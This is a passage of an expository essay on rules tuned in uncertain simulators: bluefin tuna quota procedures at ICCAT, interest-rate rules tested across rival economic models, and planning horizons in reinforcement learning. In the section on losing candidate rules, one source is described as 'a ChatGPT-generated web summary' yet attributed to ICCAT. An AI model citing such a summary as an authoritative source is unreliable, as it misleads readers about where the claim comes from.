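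The designers also tripled the weights of three western indices because the median western catch limit otherwise dropped steeply in the simulated 2030s. These indices now make up 78% of the western average, up from about 54%. That looks like a reasonable way to avoid a disruptive cut, but the designers would have had no reason to do it without the simulations.

### The candidates that lost

García and colleagues count about seven groups testing candidate rules in 2021. Some rules fitted a small population model to the data every time they set a quota, some aimed at a standard level of fishing pressure, and at least one used a neural network trained on data from the simulators. The network needed retraining that year after the scientists refitted the simulators. According to ICCAT's *Atlantic Bluefin Tuna MSE* (2026), a ChatGPT-generated web summary, two candidates reached the commission for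 the final choice in 2022.

ICCAT's summary doesn't explain why BR won, so we can only guess whether BR's simplicity was the reason. That simplicity does let any delegate check the quota with a spreadsheet. A network learns the whole relationship between the data and the fish from the simulators, whereas BR takes only a few numbers from them. BR should therefore be less sensitive to errors in the simulators, though the events of 2025 showed that it isn't immune.

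### Exceptional circumstances

Fisheries bodies agree in advance on conditions, called *exceptional circumstances*, under which they will stop relying on the rule and ask the scientists again, in case the real stock lies outside the range they tested. Under ICCAT's 2023 protocol, these arise when the stock or the fishery is in a state that the tests didn't treat as plausible, when the data the rule needs are missing or no longer suitable, or when the catch exceeds the limit. A common test for the first condition is whether each new index value falls inside the central 95% of the values that the simulators projected when the rule was tested.

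This partly answers Lanzani's question of how an agent should respond when all its models start to fail. Good news can also trigger the check. In 2026 scientists advising CCSBT, the commission for southern bluefin tuna, judged that a very high catch rate in 2025 was an exceptional circumstance. CCSBT took the advice into account and set a limit of 23,647 tonnes a year for 2027–2029.

The protocol can only detect problems that show up in the data. If an index stays inside its range, the simulators predicted the trend, but several simulators with very different numbers of fish can predict the same trend.

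### Counting relatives

In 2025 ICCAT's scientists used *close-kin mark-recapture* to estimate the absolute size of the western stock directly, which the indices can't do. Researchers take DNA from many fish and count the closely related pairs. In the simplest version, every young fish has two parents among *N* adults, so a randomly chosen adult is a parent of a given young fish with probability 2/*N*. If you sample *a* adults and *j* young fish, you expect 2*aj*/*N* parent–offspring pairs, so fewer pairs imply a larger population. With 1,000 of each and 50 pairs, *N* is about 2 × 1,000 × 1,000 / 50 = 40,000.

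Earlier in 2025 ICCAT's bluefin group had called for a "lite-reconditioning": adding the new estimate to the existing simulators and refitting them without changing anything else. The refit raised the median simulator's estimate of the western stock in 2016 from about 0.7 to about 1.0 of the size that gives the maximum sustainable yield. The western grid also shrank, since there was no longer any reason to keep two values for the stock's size.

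BR looked too cautious in the revised simulators. In Butterworth's first reruns, the unchanged rule raised the western stock's chance of being in the green quadrant from 60% to 87%, and the eastern stock's chance rose to 66%. Retuning the rule to the original targets raised the western limit and reversed the sign of one tuning parameter, so that it pushed western quotas up over time instead of down.

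The quotas from the retuned rule changed as the scientists revised the details. With some index values still missing, the first version raised the eastern quota by 20%, the maximum allowed, and the western quota by 5%. The scientists then corrected two of the simulators, which made the eastern quotas more conservative, and assumed an error of 20% instead of 5% in the close-kin estimate, which lowered both quotas. The final version, BR*, raised the eastern quota by 11% and the western quota by 9%.

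The scientific committee couldn't agree on whether the new estimate counted as an exceptional circumstance. ICCAT (2025), a presentation to the commission, gave both arguments. Those against pointed to the protocol's reference to "states not previously considered to be plausible". The revised biomass was within the range that the original simulators covered, so the rule had been tested for a stock of this size. Those in favour replied that the estimate had substantially changed both the picture of the western stock and how well the rule met its targets.

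Both sides had the facts right, but they disagreed because the tests used the grid in two ways. The robustness tests depended on which possibilities were in the grid, and none of these was new. The tuning target of 60%, however, was an average over the whole grid, so it also depended on the weight given to each possibility, and the new estimate had shifted those weights a long way. A worst-case rule would have been affected much less. The protocol included a test for whether the world fell outside the grid, but it didn't test whether the grid's weights were wrong.

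In ICCAT's *BFT-Bluefin tuna (Thunnus thynnus)*, its scientific advice for 2025, the committee offered the commission both versions.

| Annual limit, in tonnes | East | West |
|---|---|---|
| 2023–2025 | 40,570 | 2,726 |
| BR, for 2026–2028 | 48,403 | 2,568 |
| BR*, for 2026–2028 | 45,191 | 2,963 |
| Commission's decision, 2026–2028 | 48,403 | 3,081.6 |

### What the commission did with the advice

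At its November 2025 meeting in Seville, the commission chose the higher number for the east but set a western limit that matched neither number. In Recommendation 25-05, ICCAT (2025) started from BR's 2,568 tonnes because nobody had confirmed exceptional circumstances. It noted that the protocol tolerates catches of up to 120% of the rule's output, and it set the limit at exactly 120%. ICCAT (2025) told the press that the new limits were "based on the current management procedure".

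This probably does little harm in the west in the revised simulators, since 3,081.6 tonnes is only 4% more than BR* would allow. But the tolerance was meant to absorb small overshoots, and the commission used it up in advance. The recommendation does make any western catch above 3,081.6 tonnes an exceptional circumstance.

That clause mattered within weeks, when the United States announced on 27 January that it would keep reporting its recreational catch of bluefin but would no longer count it against its quota of 1,572 tonnes. ICCAT's *Letter from the United States Delegation regarding recreational catches* (2026) collects the correspondence. Canada, the European Union and Japan all objected. Canada wrote that the simulations had assumed a total that included every source of deaths, and that leaving out the recreational catch would invalidate all the test results. The EU wrote that doing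 so would create exceptional circumstances and that the US would have to make up for its excess the following year. ICCAT's secretariat and the chair of the panel in charge also read the rules differently from the US, but neither has the authority to interpret them.

Japan put the American recreational catch at 451 tonnes in 2024. If it stays at that level and everyone else takes their full quota, the western catch will be about 3,530 tonnes, or 38% above the rule's output. Fish simulators don't usually account for the possibility that a government will reinterpret the limit.

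The stocks look healthy so far. ICCAT's *Report of the Second 2026 Intersessional Meeting* (2026) estimates that fishing pressure in 2024, before the new limits, was 0.73 of its benchmark in the east and 0.69 in the west, so overfishing wasn't happening in either area. The scientists found no major concern in July and left the formal check for exceptional circumstances to September.

The commission met again in Vilamoura, Portugal, from 16 to 23 November 2026. *Unos 60 países negociarán en Portugal las cuotas de atunes* (Ruta Pesquera, 2026), published on the opening day, reported that bluefin was stable this year and its quotas weren't due to change. The negotiations centred on tropical tunas, Mediterranean swordfish and sharks. *More Tuna for Belize Under New Atlantic Agreement* (Mattu, 2026) reports a larger bigeye allocation for Belize and new protection for blue marlin.

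### The next simulator may be simpler

ICCAT plans to review the rule by 2028 and hopes to build new simulators for it. The candidate is a simpler, two-stock model called multiSA. ICCAT's *Report of the 2026 First Intersessional Meeting* (2026) records the decision to give it four areas instead of the seven in the old simulators.

By July the model still had no acceptable fit, because small changes in the calculation gave different answers. Its data sources also disagreed. Few of the tagged fish have a known birthplace, and the estimates of how the stocks mix lump together fleets that catch different proportions of each stock. A small group recommended starting from very simple assumptions and adding complexity only once the model is stable. It suggested dropping the seasons, and the wider meeting also discussed using only two areas.

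One of the main uncertainties in the old grid concerns a burst of young eastern fish between 1990 and the early 2000s. ICCAT's scientists noted in July that illegal catches are known to have occurred in the same period, and that the burst may be an artifact of making a model account for them. The grid also leaves out possible interbreeding between the eastern and western stocks. Researchers have found larvae with genes from both stocks in the Slope Sea, off the north-eastern United States, which suggests that the two interbreed there. The simulators treat the stocks as separate, and the scientists don't yet know enough about the Slope Sea to add it.

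A designer can't just keep the rule simple and put the complexity into the simulator, because the simulator can also become too complex for its data, like the epidemic model with 900 parameters. A model that won't converge doesn't affect BR itself, which needs only the indices, but it does affect BR's tuning.

### A simpler rule or a better solution?

In *An Evaluation of the Implicit Management Procedure Used for Some ICES Roundfish Stocks*, Kell and colleagues (2005) simulated how ICES, the body that advises European governments on fish quotas, produced its advice on North Atlantic roundfish (cod and similar species). The simulation covered the whole cycle, including the assessment and the quota. Even when the simulated scientists knew the state of the stock perfectly, stocks could crash at fishing levels that standard projections rated as safe, so better assessments alone would not have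 fixed the problem. Kell and colleagues recommended richer simulators and simpler rules.

Delay is one way this can happen. Suppose a run of bad years shrinks a stock by 30% a year, and the quota is 30% of the stock two years ago, which is known exactly. The quota is then 0.3/0.7², or 61%, of the fish now in the water. The delay for bluefin is longer, since the limit for 2028 is based on data from 2022 to 2024, about five years earlier on average. Such a delay is more tolerable when the fish are long-lived and when the rule adjusts slowly, as in the canal.

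In *Pretty Darn Good Control*, Montealegre-Mora and colleagues (2023) argue for the other side, that an approximate solution of a more accurate model can be better than the exact solution of a simplified one. Their simulated fishery has three interacting species, too many for the usual methods of finding an exact optimum. They trained a neural network by trial and error to set the catch from the current state of the fishery, without giving it the equations. The network's rule earned more and was safer for the fish than any rule that takes a constant share of the stock every year. Constant-share rules are standard in fisheries, and BR is close to one. The network's rule was also simple enough to interpret.

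A smaller example shows how much an ignored species can matter. Species x competes with species y for food, and the fishery takes x at rate h:

dx/dt = x(1 − x − y/2) − hx
dy/dt = y(1 − y − x/2)

Without fishing, both species settle at 2/3. A manager might ignore y but correctly measure x's unfished size and its growth rate of 1 when both species are scarce. That manager will choose h = 1/2, the exact optimum for a single species, and expect a catch of 0.167 a year. In the two-species model, x settles at (4/3)(1/2 − h), which is zero at h = 1/2. The fishery disappears because y takes over the food as boats remove x. The best rate in this model is 1/4, with a catch of 0.083 a year. Someone who tests only the rates 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and so on in the same model will find that 0.2 and 0.3 tie for the largest catch, 0.080 a year, which is 96% of the best.

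The crude search wins easily, but it is also a management strategy evaluation, since it tunes a simple rule in a richer simulator. The two camps therefore agree that the exact optimum of a simple model can be a bad guide, but disagree about how flexible the tuned rule should be. Montealegre-Mora and colleagues show that even the best constant share can be too rigid.

But their main comparison scores the network in the same model it trained in, which is the most favourable case for a flexible rule. In the canal, the rule that included the delay was also the best in its own simulator, and it diverged when the delay changed. For bluefin, a single new measurement changed the western stock's status in the simulators from depleted to healthy. With simulators that uncertain, I expect much of a flexible rule's advantage to disappear, but nobody has published a bluefin comparison that settles this.

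### "Ignorance disguised as mathematics"

In 2009, the fisheries scientists Rochet and Rice objected to the whole approach in a paper titled *Simulation-Based Management Strategy Evaluation: Ignorance Disguised as Mathematics?* They argued that simulators replace quantities nobody can measure well with probability distributions, and processes nobody understands with more or less arbitrary formulas, so the results look like calculated risks. They were especially worried about estimates of rare disasters, because these depend on the tails of the distributions, where there are hardly any data.

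The tails of the distribution assumed for the yearly number of young fish matter a great deal. Suppose a stock collapses in any year when that number falls three standard deviations below average. Under a bell curve this happens about once in 740 years. Under a common alternative with heavier tails (Student's t with three degrees of freedom, scaled to the same standard deviation), it happens about once in 144 years. Few fisheries have records long enough to distinguish the two distributions.

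Butterworth and nine colleagues replied in 2010 with *Purported Flaws in Management Strategy Evaluation*. They accepted that modellers need to represent uncertainty carefully and document their work, and that tail risks are hard to estimate. But they argued that the main purpose of an evaluation is to compare rules and see which hold up under many assumptions, not to measure the absolute risk of any of them. A simulator can give the wrong probability of collapse and still rank the rules correctly. Rochet and Rice seemed to want more human judgement in the yearly advice, but Butterworth and colleagues thought this would lead managers to react to noise. They wanted scientists to use their judgement every few years, when they review the simulators and the rule.

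The reply is convincing about comparisons, but the bluefin rule also depends on an absolute number. Its designers tuned it to a 60% chance of a healthy stock, and one new measurement raised the western figure to 87%. The rule had therefore been more cautious than intended, and its output for the western fleets was about 400 tonnes a year too low. The error could as easily have been in the other direction. The measurement also arrived three years before the review was due, and the scientists had no agreed way to decide whether to wait.

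## Interest-rate rules tested in rival models of the economy

The tuna scientists built their simulators by varying a few assumptions within one model. Central banks have models that differ in a more basic assumption, whether people look ahead when they spend money and set prices. Since the 1990s economists have tuned interest-rate rules in one of these models and then tested them in the others.

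An interest-rate rule is a formula that sets the central bank's short-term rate from a few economic figures. The best known comes from the Stanford economist John Taylor. Fuhrer and Olivei (2017), in *Rules and Discretion*, give Taylor's 1993 version as

i = π + 0.5(π − 2) + 0.5y + 2.

Here i is the interest rate, π is inflation, and y is the *output gap*, the percentage by which output exceeds its trend. The 2 in the brackets is the inflation target, and the last 2 is the normal interest rate after subtracting inflation. With inflation at 2% and no output gap, the rule gives 4%. With inflation at 4% and output 1% below trend, it gives 4 + 1 − 0.5 + 2 = 6.5%. Each extra point of inflation raises the rate by 1.5 points, so borrowing becomes more expensive even after allowing for inflation.

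### When uncertainty calls for caution

The usual argument for moving interest rates cautiously comes from a 1967 paper by the economist William Brainard. Suppose the bank wants to move output by y*, and each unit of action moves it by an uncertain amount with mean b and variance s². The expected squared miss from an action u is

(bu − y*)² + s²u².

Setting the derivative to zero gives u = b·y*/(b² + s²). If b = 1 and s = 0.5, the best action is u = y*/1.25, or 80% of the full response. The expected squared miss is then 0.20·y*², compared with 0.25·y*² for the full response. Uncertainty that doesn't depend on the action, such as a random shock to output, doesn't change the best action, so certainty equivalence still holds.

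The Bank of England's *Monetary policy and uncertainty* describes staff research on whether the argument could justify a slower, smoother response to shocks. Alan Blinder, then vice-chairman of the Federal Reserve, used the argument in 1995 to defend "stodginess".

The argument takes the public's expectations as given. *A Pitfall of Cautiousness in Monetary Policy* (Dupraz, Guilloux-Nefussi and Penalver, 2020) shows that this is a mistake for a central bank. Suppose a shock would push inflation one point above target, and the bank offsets 80% of any excess. If firms expected no excess, 0.2 points would remain. But firms that expect some excess raise their prices further, until the excess matches their expectations at 0.25 points. The shock and the expectations then add up to 1.25 points, of which the bank offsets 80%, or 1 point, leaving 0.25. The bank has done as much as it would have without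 caution, and inflation is still off target. If firms take time to recognise the shock, the bank can start cautiously, but it must eventually set the same rate as a bank with no such doubts.

Uncertainty about how long inflation lasts also calls for stronger action, a result that the Banque de France's *A pitfall of cautiousness* (2024) credits to a 2002 paper by Söderström. A bigger action increases uncertainty in Brainard's problem, but here it reduces uncertainty by leaving less inflation to persist. Suppose next period's inflation is a times this period's, minus the action, and the goal is to minimize the sum of the squares of inflation and action over time. If a is always 1, the best action offsets 62% of inflation. If a varies from period to period around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, the best action offsets 69%.

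### Different models, same data

In all these examples, the planner knows the form of the model, but central banks often don't. *Robustness of Simple Monetary Policy Rules under Model Uncertainty* (Levin, Wieland and Williams, 1998, published as a book chapter in 1999) compared four models of the American economy. The smallest explains all spending with one equation, while the Federal Reserve staff's model splits it into 17 components. All four assume *rational expectations*, meaning that people forecast as well as the model does.

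*The Performance of Forecast-Based Monetary Policy Rules under Model Uncertainty* (2003), a second paper by the same economists, added a fifth model with only two equations. In the four larger models, the effect of a surprise rise in the interest rate on inflation peaks after three to nine quarters, depending on the model. Yet the persistence of inflation and output in all four falls almost entirely within the margin of error of the American data, so we can't tell from the data which model is right.

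The objective the central bank should pursue also depends on the model. Economists can derive the weight the bank should put on steady output from households' welfare, but Levin and Williams (2003), in *Robust Monetary Policy with Competing Reference Models*, note that the result depends on how wage and price contracts end. The weight on output is about 1% of the weight on inflation if contracts expire at random, but the two weights are about equal if contracts last a fixed time.

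### Tuned in one model, run in the others

The 1998 study scored each rule by a weighted sum of the variances of inflation and the output gap. It also capped how much the interest rate could move from quarter to quarter, because otherwise the best rules change it wildly. A computer then searched for the best ρ, α and β in

i(t) = ρ·i(t−1) + (1 − ρ)·π + α·π + β·y,

leaving out the constants. With ρ = 0 and α = β = 0.5 this is the Taylor rule. A larger ρ ties the rate more closely to last quarter's, which economists call *interest-rate smoothing*. At ρ = 1 the bank starts from the previous rate and adjusts it.

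The best ρ was between 0.84 and 1.1 in all four models. In the Federal Reserve model, one rule with ρ = 1 gave a standard deviation of 1.41 points for the output gap and 1.65 for inflation. A Taylor rule with a doubled output response gave 2.21 and 2.02, although the interest rate changed by about the same amount each quarter under both rules.

Complicated rules performed only slightly better than simple ones. In the smallest model, an eight-parameter rule that used every variable the bank could observe performed almost the same as the three-parameter rule. In another model, a 12-parameter rule that responded separately to each type of spending brought a visible but modest improvement.

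The economists then ran two rules with ρ = 1 they had tuned in the Federal Reserve model in the other three models. In two of these, the rules came within about 5% of the best three-parameter rule that moved the interest rate as much. In the smallest model, they were 16% and 29% worse than the best such rule. The 12-parameter rules did fairly well in the Federal Reserve model but much worse than simple rules in Taylor's multi-country model, because the search had fitted their coefficients to details of the model they came from.

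Many central banks respond to forecast inflation instead of current inflation, so they use their forecasting model as a planning model. The 2003 paper found that responding to forecasts helped little. The best rules used forecasts at most a year ahead, and they cut the loss by no more than 20% in any model and by 5% or less in three of the five. Rules that responded to inflation forecasts two or more years ahead often allowed *multiple equilibria*, in which output and inflation can jump just because people expect them to.

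Levin and colleagues also tested what happens when the bank's forecasts come from the same wrong model as its rule. With equal weights on inflation and output, a rule tuned in one model was only 3% worse than the best simple rule in Taylor's model when its forecasts were accurate, but 32% worse when they came from the wrong model. Wrong forecasts sometimes gave better results. A rule tuned in the smallest of the original four models and run in another was 41% worse with accurate forecasts but 19% worse with wrong ones. With wrong forecasts, no rule was more than 45% worse than the best simple rule.

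### Where slow-moving rules fail

Levin and Williams made the test harder by including a model without rational expectations among their three. In the forward-looking model, today's spending and prices depend on what people expect. In the backward-looking model, they depend only on the past, so the central bank's future plans have no effect. The third is a hybrid in which people look ahead but habits and past prices also matter. The loss was the variance of inflation plus weighted variances of the output gap and of quarterly changes in the interest rate.

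The table shows how much worse each three-parameter rule did than the best possible policy for each model, with weights of 1 on output and 0.5 on interest-rate changes.

| Rule | ρ | Forward-looking model | Hybrid model | Backward-looking model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned in the forward-looking model | 1.5 | 4% | 48% | unstable |
| Tuned in the hybrid model | 0.9 | 24% | 10% | 581% |
| Tuned in the backward-looking model | 0.1 | 50% | 32% | 1% |
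| Lowest average loss over all three | 0.6 | 26% | 15% | 12% |
| Smallest worst loss over all three | 0.9 | 27% | 10% | 89% |

For comparison, Levin and Williams calculate that the same loss in the United States was about 125% higher in the 1970s than in the 1990s. They would accept a rule that is 25% or even 50% worse than the best, but not one that is much more than 100% worse.

They also tried each model's fully optimal rule, which can use any pattern of past and expected future values. In its own model, the optimal rule gained little over the three-parameter rule, which came within 4% of it in the forward-looking model and 10% in the hybrid. In the hybrid model, the forward-looking model's optimal rule did 84% worse than the best rule, while its three-parameter rule did 48% worse. But the three-parameter rule wasn't always safer. In the backward-looking model, the hybrid model's optimal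 rule did 68% worse than the best rule, while its three-parameter rule did 581% worse.

When people look ahead, smoothing works because spending depends on long-term interest rates, which reflect the short-term rates people expect over the coming years. If people know the bank moves slowly, they take a small rise now as a sign of a long period of higher rates, and the long-term rate jumps at once. The 1998 study checked this by changing two of its models so that spending depended only on the short-term rate. The best ρ fell from 0.85–0.95 to 0.56–0.80 in one model and from 1.0–1.1 to 0.75–1.0 in the other.

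When people look back, the bank gets no such help, and its slow response adds another delay. A stripped-down economy shows the problem. Measure everything from its normal level. Next quarter's inflation is this quarter's plus k times the output gap, and next quarter's output gap is −c times the interest rate after inflation. A rule like Taylor's, with no output response, sets that rate at α times inflation. Inflation then follows

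π(t+1) = π(t) − θ·π(t−1), with θ = kcα,

which is the canal with a one-step delay. It is stable for any θ between 0 and 1.

Now let the bank add απ to its previous interest rate every quarter, as it would with ρ = 1. Trying π(t) = zᵗ gives

z³ − 2z² + (1 + kc(α − 1))z + kc = 0,

which has a root of size above 1 for every positive α. The bank keeps raising the rate for as long as inflation is above target, so the rate is still very high when inflation gets back there, and inflation falls far below. With kc = 0.1 and α = 0.5, the cycles last about eight years, and each is about seven times as large as the one before. A strong response to output can stabilise this small economy, but in the model that Levin and Williams used, rules with ρ near 1 usually fail even with one.

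Making a rule robust to small errors in a single planning model can leave it more vulnerable if the model itself is wrong. In 2001 the economist Marc Giannoni looked for a rule that would still work well if the forward-looking model's parameters were somewhat wrong. The rule he found smoothed the interest rate even more than the optimal rule for that model. Rules that smooth this much are always unstable in the backward-looking model.

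### Averaging over models or guarding against the worst

The Bayesian approach to choosing one rule for several models gives each model a probability and minimises the average loss. The worst-case approach minimises the largest loss across the models. The last two rows of the table show the results, with equal probabilities for the average.

The worst-case rule does badly in the backward-looking model because the hybrid economy is more volatile. Even the best policy for the hybrid model has a loss of 19.5, against 11.3 in the backward-looking model and 9.6 in the forward-looking one. Minimising the largest loss therefore mostly means reducing the loss in the hybrid model. Compared with the averaged rule, the worst-case rule cuts the hybrid loss from 22.5 to 21.5 but raises the backward-looking loss from 12.7 to 21.5. The forward-looking model has no influence on the worst-case rule because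 its loss is never the largest.

A planner could instead minimise the largest *regret*, the amount by which a rule falls short of the best policy for a given model. The averaged rule does much better by this measure: its largest regret is 3.0, compared with 10.2 for the worst-case rule. Using regret removes the problem of unequal volatility, but the planner must still decide which models to include.

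Averaging across models requires probabilities that nobody really knows, but they hardly matter here. If the forward-looking and hybrid models are equally likely, the rule tuned in the hybrid model has a lower expected loss than the averaged rule only when the backward-looking model has less than about a 1% chance of being right. A rule that is unstable in one model has an infinite expected loss, however small that model's probability. These calculations overstate the danger somewhat because they assume the central bank follows the rule forever. A real central bank would drop a rule that was visibly making inflation swing out of control.

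Levin and Williams use *fault-tolerance* curves to explain why compromise is possible. For each model they take the best rule, vary one coefficient while holding the other two fixed, and plot the extra loss. If the curves are flat, very different rules can all do well, and a compromise adds little loss. If one model's curve is steep and the others are flat, the compromise should be close to the best rule for the model with the steep curve. If the curves are steep around different values, no rule works well in every model.

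With equal weights on inflation and output, the curves are fairly flat. The main limits are that ρ shouldn't exceed about 0.75, because of the backward-looking model, and that α shouldn't be too large, because of the hybrid model. The averaged rule stays within both limits. Giving it six parameters instead of three hardly helps, but forcing ρ to zero raises the average loss by 10%.

When the objective puts no weight on output, losses rise steeply as β, the response to output, moves away from its best value, and that value differs between models. The models where people look ahead need almost no response to output, because a firm response to inflation steadies expectations directly. The backward-looking model needs a large response because the bank can affect inflation only through output. The averaged rule is about 60% worse than the best on average and 127% worse in the forward-looking model.

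The curves vary one coefficient at a time, so they can miss the effect of changing several together. Doyle's satellite passed this kind of test but failed when two errors, each harmless alone, were combined. Levin and Williams acknowledge this weakness and for that reason also ran the full search over all three coefficients.

### When the models share an assumption

Thomas Sargent objected in 1999 that the four models might have given the same result mostly because they were similar. All four assumed rational expectations, and in all of them monetary policy worked mainly through long-term interest rates. The finding that ρ near 1 worked best in each model therefore did not amount to four independent tests.

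The 2003 paper with five models has the same weakness. It recommends a benchmark rule that adds 0.4 times the excess in forecast inflation and 0.4 times the output gap to the previous interest rate. With a weight of 1/3 or 1 on output, the rule came within 20% of the best simple rule in every model. But all five models had rational expectations, and the rule has ρ = 1, which usually leads to instability in the backward-looking model.

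The best remedy is to include a model that breaks the shared assumption, which moved the recommended ρ from about 1 to 0.6. Levin and Williams also ran their averaged rule in five models they hadn't used for tuning. With the weights in the table, it was 5% worse than the best policy in one, 29% worse in Taylor's, and about 50% worse in the other three. So a rule that protects against a backward-looking economy can perform quite a lot worse than the best policy if people do look ahead.

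Their three models still share assumptions. In each, the bank knows the coefficients and the exact output gap, though economists often revise their estimates of the gap years later. Levin, Onatski and colleagues (2005), in *Monetary Policy Under Uncertainty in Micro-Founded Macroeconometric Models*, found a simple rule for stabilising wages that held up well when they varied parameters and shocks. But the best policy changed a great deal when they changed how the model described wage contracts, which varying the parameters alone would not have shown.

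### Rules and models in use now

Economists can now run such tests more easily because Volker Wieland and others maintain the Macroeconomic Model Data Base, an online collection of models in a common format. In *Evaluating Rules in the Fed's Report and Measuring Discretion*, Cochrane, Taylor and Wieland used seven of its models to test rules that the Federal Reserve has published since 2017 in its reports to Congress. The five published rules were the Taylor rule, a version that responds twice as strongly to output, a first-difference rule with ρ = 1, and two rules that make up for periods when the interest rate can't go below zero. The paper leaves out the last two because its tests ignore the zero limit.

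The first-difference rule did very well in most of the forward-looking models. In one estimated model, it cut the standard deviation of inflation from 4.50 under the Taylor rule to 1.39, with slightly larger swings in output. But it made the backward-looking model unstable. The Taylor rule was rarely the best but worked in all seven models. If the central bank fixes the interest rate, a backward-looking economy is unstable and a forward-looking one has many equilibria. The Taylor rule avoids both problems by raising the rate by more than the rise in inflation.

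The details of the best rule still depend on the model. Cochrane and colleagues cite a 2018 comparison of 100 rules. In a widely used academic model, the best rule had coefficients of 1.0 on the inflation gap and 0.3 on output. In the Federal Reserve's model, the best coefficients were 0.1 and 1.0.

Central banks use the rules only as a guide. Tatar and Wieland find that the rules clearly implied higher rates in 2021, when inflation rose, but the Federal Reserve didn't raise rates until spring 2022. By 2024 the rules gave rates below the actual rate.

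The rules' output also depends on numbers that nobody can observe, such as the normal interest rate after inflation. According to the Federal Reserve's *Monetary Policy* (2026), part of its July report to Congress, the bank had kept its rate at 3.5–3.75% since the start of the year, while inflation was above the 2% target. The original Taylor rule assumes a normal rate of 2% after inflation. With no output gap, it gives the bank's rate when inflation is about 1.7–1.8%, so the bank's policy looks too loose. If the normal rate is 1%, the rule gives the same rate when inflation is 2.3–2.5%.

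Newer *heterogeneous-agent* models track a whole distribution of income and wealth instead of assuming that one typical household can represent everyone. Some earlier models had partly dropped that assumption. In Levin and Williams's hybrid, for example, households that simply spend their income account for 26% of consumption. Tracking the whole distribution could matter for interest-rate smoothing, because a household with no savings and no access to credit can't spend more today just because it expects lower interest rates next year. Its spending depends more on its wages, so the central bank's promises may have less effect, or at least affect spending in a different way.

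McKay and Wolf offer a way to judge rules without choosing among these models. An older method, which Christopher Sims and Tao Zha proposed in 1995, starts from the measured effect of a surprise change in interest rates. It then adds a new surprise every quarter, just large enough to make the rate follow the rule under study. This method needs no full model, but it assumes that people are surprised every quarter by a rule they would soon learn to expect. McKay and Wolf instead combine a surprise about the current rate with news about future rates, all announced at the start, so that people know the whole path in advance. Their method is valid for many models, with equal or unequal households, as long as people respond to the expected path of interest rates and not to the rule behind it. However, it needs separate evidence on how the economy responds to news about rates at many dates, and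 economists have measured only a few such responses.

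## Random decision problems in which planning less far ahead earns more

Anyone who plans with a model must decide how far ahead to plan. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) found that planners with a roughly estimated model did better when they looked only a few steps ahead, even though their score counted rewards much further off.

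The discount factor γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1, sets how far ahead a planner looks. A reward k steps away counts γᵏ times as much as the same reward now. These weights add up to 1/(1 − γ), called the *effective horizon*. The effective horizon is 100 steps for γ = 0.99 and 2 steps for γ = 0.5. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts.

### The experiment

Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random Markov decision processes, each with ten states and two actions. For every state and action, they picked five possible next states at random, assigned them random probabilities, and drew an average reward between 0 and 1. They scored all policies in the true problem with γ = 0.99.

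The planning model used only the frequencies in records of 5, 10, 20 or 50 trips through the true problem, each ten steps long, with a random start and random actions. If an action in a given state had led to state 4 in two cases out of three, the model gave state 4 a probability of 2/3. Five trips yield 50 observations, or 2.5 on average for each of the 20 combinations of state and action, and fifty trips yield 25 on average. The computer then found the exact best policy for the planning model under each of eleven discount factors from 0 to 0.99, and ran each policy in the true problem. It repeated this with 1,000 sets of records per problem.

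The loss compared with the best policy was high when γ was near 0, fell to a minimum, and rose again as γ approached 0.99. On average, the best γ rose with more data but stayed between 0.4 and 0.65, a horizon of two or three steps in a problem with a true horizon of 100. The best γ also rose with more data in almost every individual problem.

Planning less far ahead also earned more when the simulator was exact but the planner could only sample it. UCT is a search method that chooses each move by simulating many possible futures. On RockSample, a standard test in which a rover looks for valuable rocks, an intermediate search depth earned the most whether UCT simulated 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 futures, and the best depth increased with that number.

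A designer who doesn't know the true problem can still choose γ by *cross-validation*. Jiang and colleagues split the records into three parts, planned with a model built from two of them, and scored the policies in a model built from the third. They rotated the parts and averaged the scores. This came close to the best fixed γ for every amount of data. The scoring model is no more detailed than the planning model, but its errors are different, so it can reveal when a policy does well only because of the planning model's errors. However, a model built from very few records can make short-sighted policies look better than they are.

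### Too many policies to choose from

Suppose many policies are equally good, and the planning model misjudges the value of each by a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The planner picks the policy that looks best, and on average it overrates its choice by 0.6 if it has two policies to choose from, 1.5 if it has ten, and 3.2 if it has a thousand. Statisticians call the same problem *overfitting* when a very flexible curve follows the noise in a few data points.

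Jiang and colleagues proved that, for fixed states, actions and rewards, the planning horizon controls how many policies are best under at least one set of transition probabilities. At γ = 0 there is only one, barring ties, which is the policy that takes the highest immediate reward. The number never falls as γ rises, because if a policy is best at a low γ, adding some chance that nothing happens at each step gives a world where it is best at a higher γ. In a problem with ten states and two actions, the number reaches at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies when γ is close to 1.

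*Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Arumugam, Abel and colleagues, 2018) estimated the count by drawing random transition probabilities. The count grew from 1 at γ = 0 to about 20 at γ = 0.99, far fewer than the worst case allows. Because the growth was gradual, a designer can use γ to limit the choice of policies by degrees.

### Reading the bound

Jiang and colleagues also proved a limit on the loss. Let H be the true effective horizon, h the planner's horizon, and R the largest reward. S and A are the numbers of states and actions, N is the number of policies in the running at horizon h, and n is the number of observations of each state–action pair. With probability at least 1 − p, the loss is at most

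R·(H − h) + 2R·h²·√( ln(2·S·A·N/p) / (2n) ).

The term R·(H − h) is the reward that the planner might miss by ignoring the distant future, and it is zero when h = H. The rest is the loss from planning with an estimated model. It shrinks as n grows, because frequencies become more accurate with more data, and it grows with the number of policies the planner chooses among and with the square of the horizon.

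If the square root, c, hardly changes with h, the limit is lowest at h = 1/(4c), so the horizon that minimizes it doubles with four times as much data. For ten states, two actions and p = 1%, this horizon is about 5 steps with 2,500 observations per pair and about 10 steps with 10,000.

The formula correctly implies that the best planning horizon gets longer with more data, but its numbers aren't much use. With 25 observations per pair, it gives a horizon covering only the immediate reward, and it guarantees only that the loss is below 99.8 out of a possible 100. The average losses in the experiment were about 5 or less. According to Arumugam and colleagues, the formula doesn't give the full horizon until there are 900,000 observations of every pair.

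The formula also depends less on overfitting than the argument for it does. Raising N from 1 to 1,024 increases the square root by only about a third, while raising the horizon from 1 to 100 multiplies h² by 10,000. Better evidence that the choice of policies matters comes from Arumugam and colleagues, who restricted the policies without changing the horizon. They planned as though some actions would be random, and in a simulated moon landing they limited the complexity of the policy. In both cases, an intermediate restriction worked best.

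### The simulation lemma

The h² comes from the way errors accumulate. Suppose the same policy runs in two models with the same rewards, all between 0 and 1. Let δ be the largest share of probability that the models assign to different next states, and let E be the largest difference between the policy's values in the two models.

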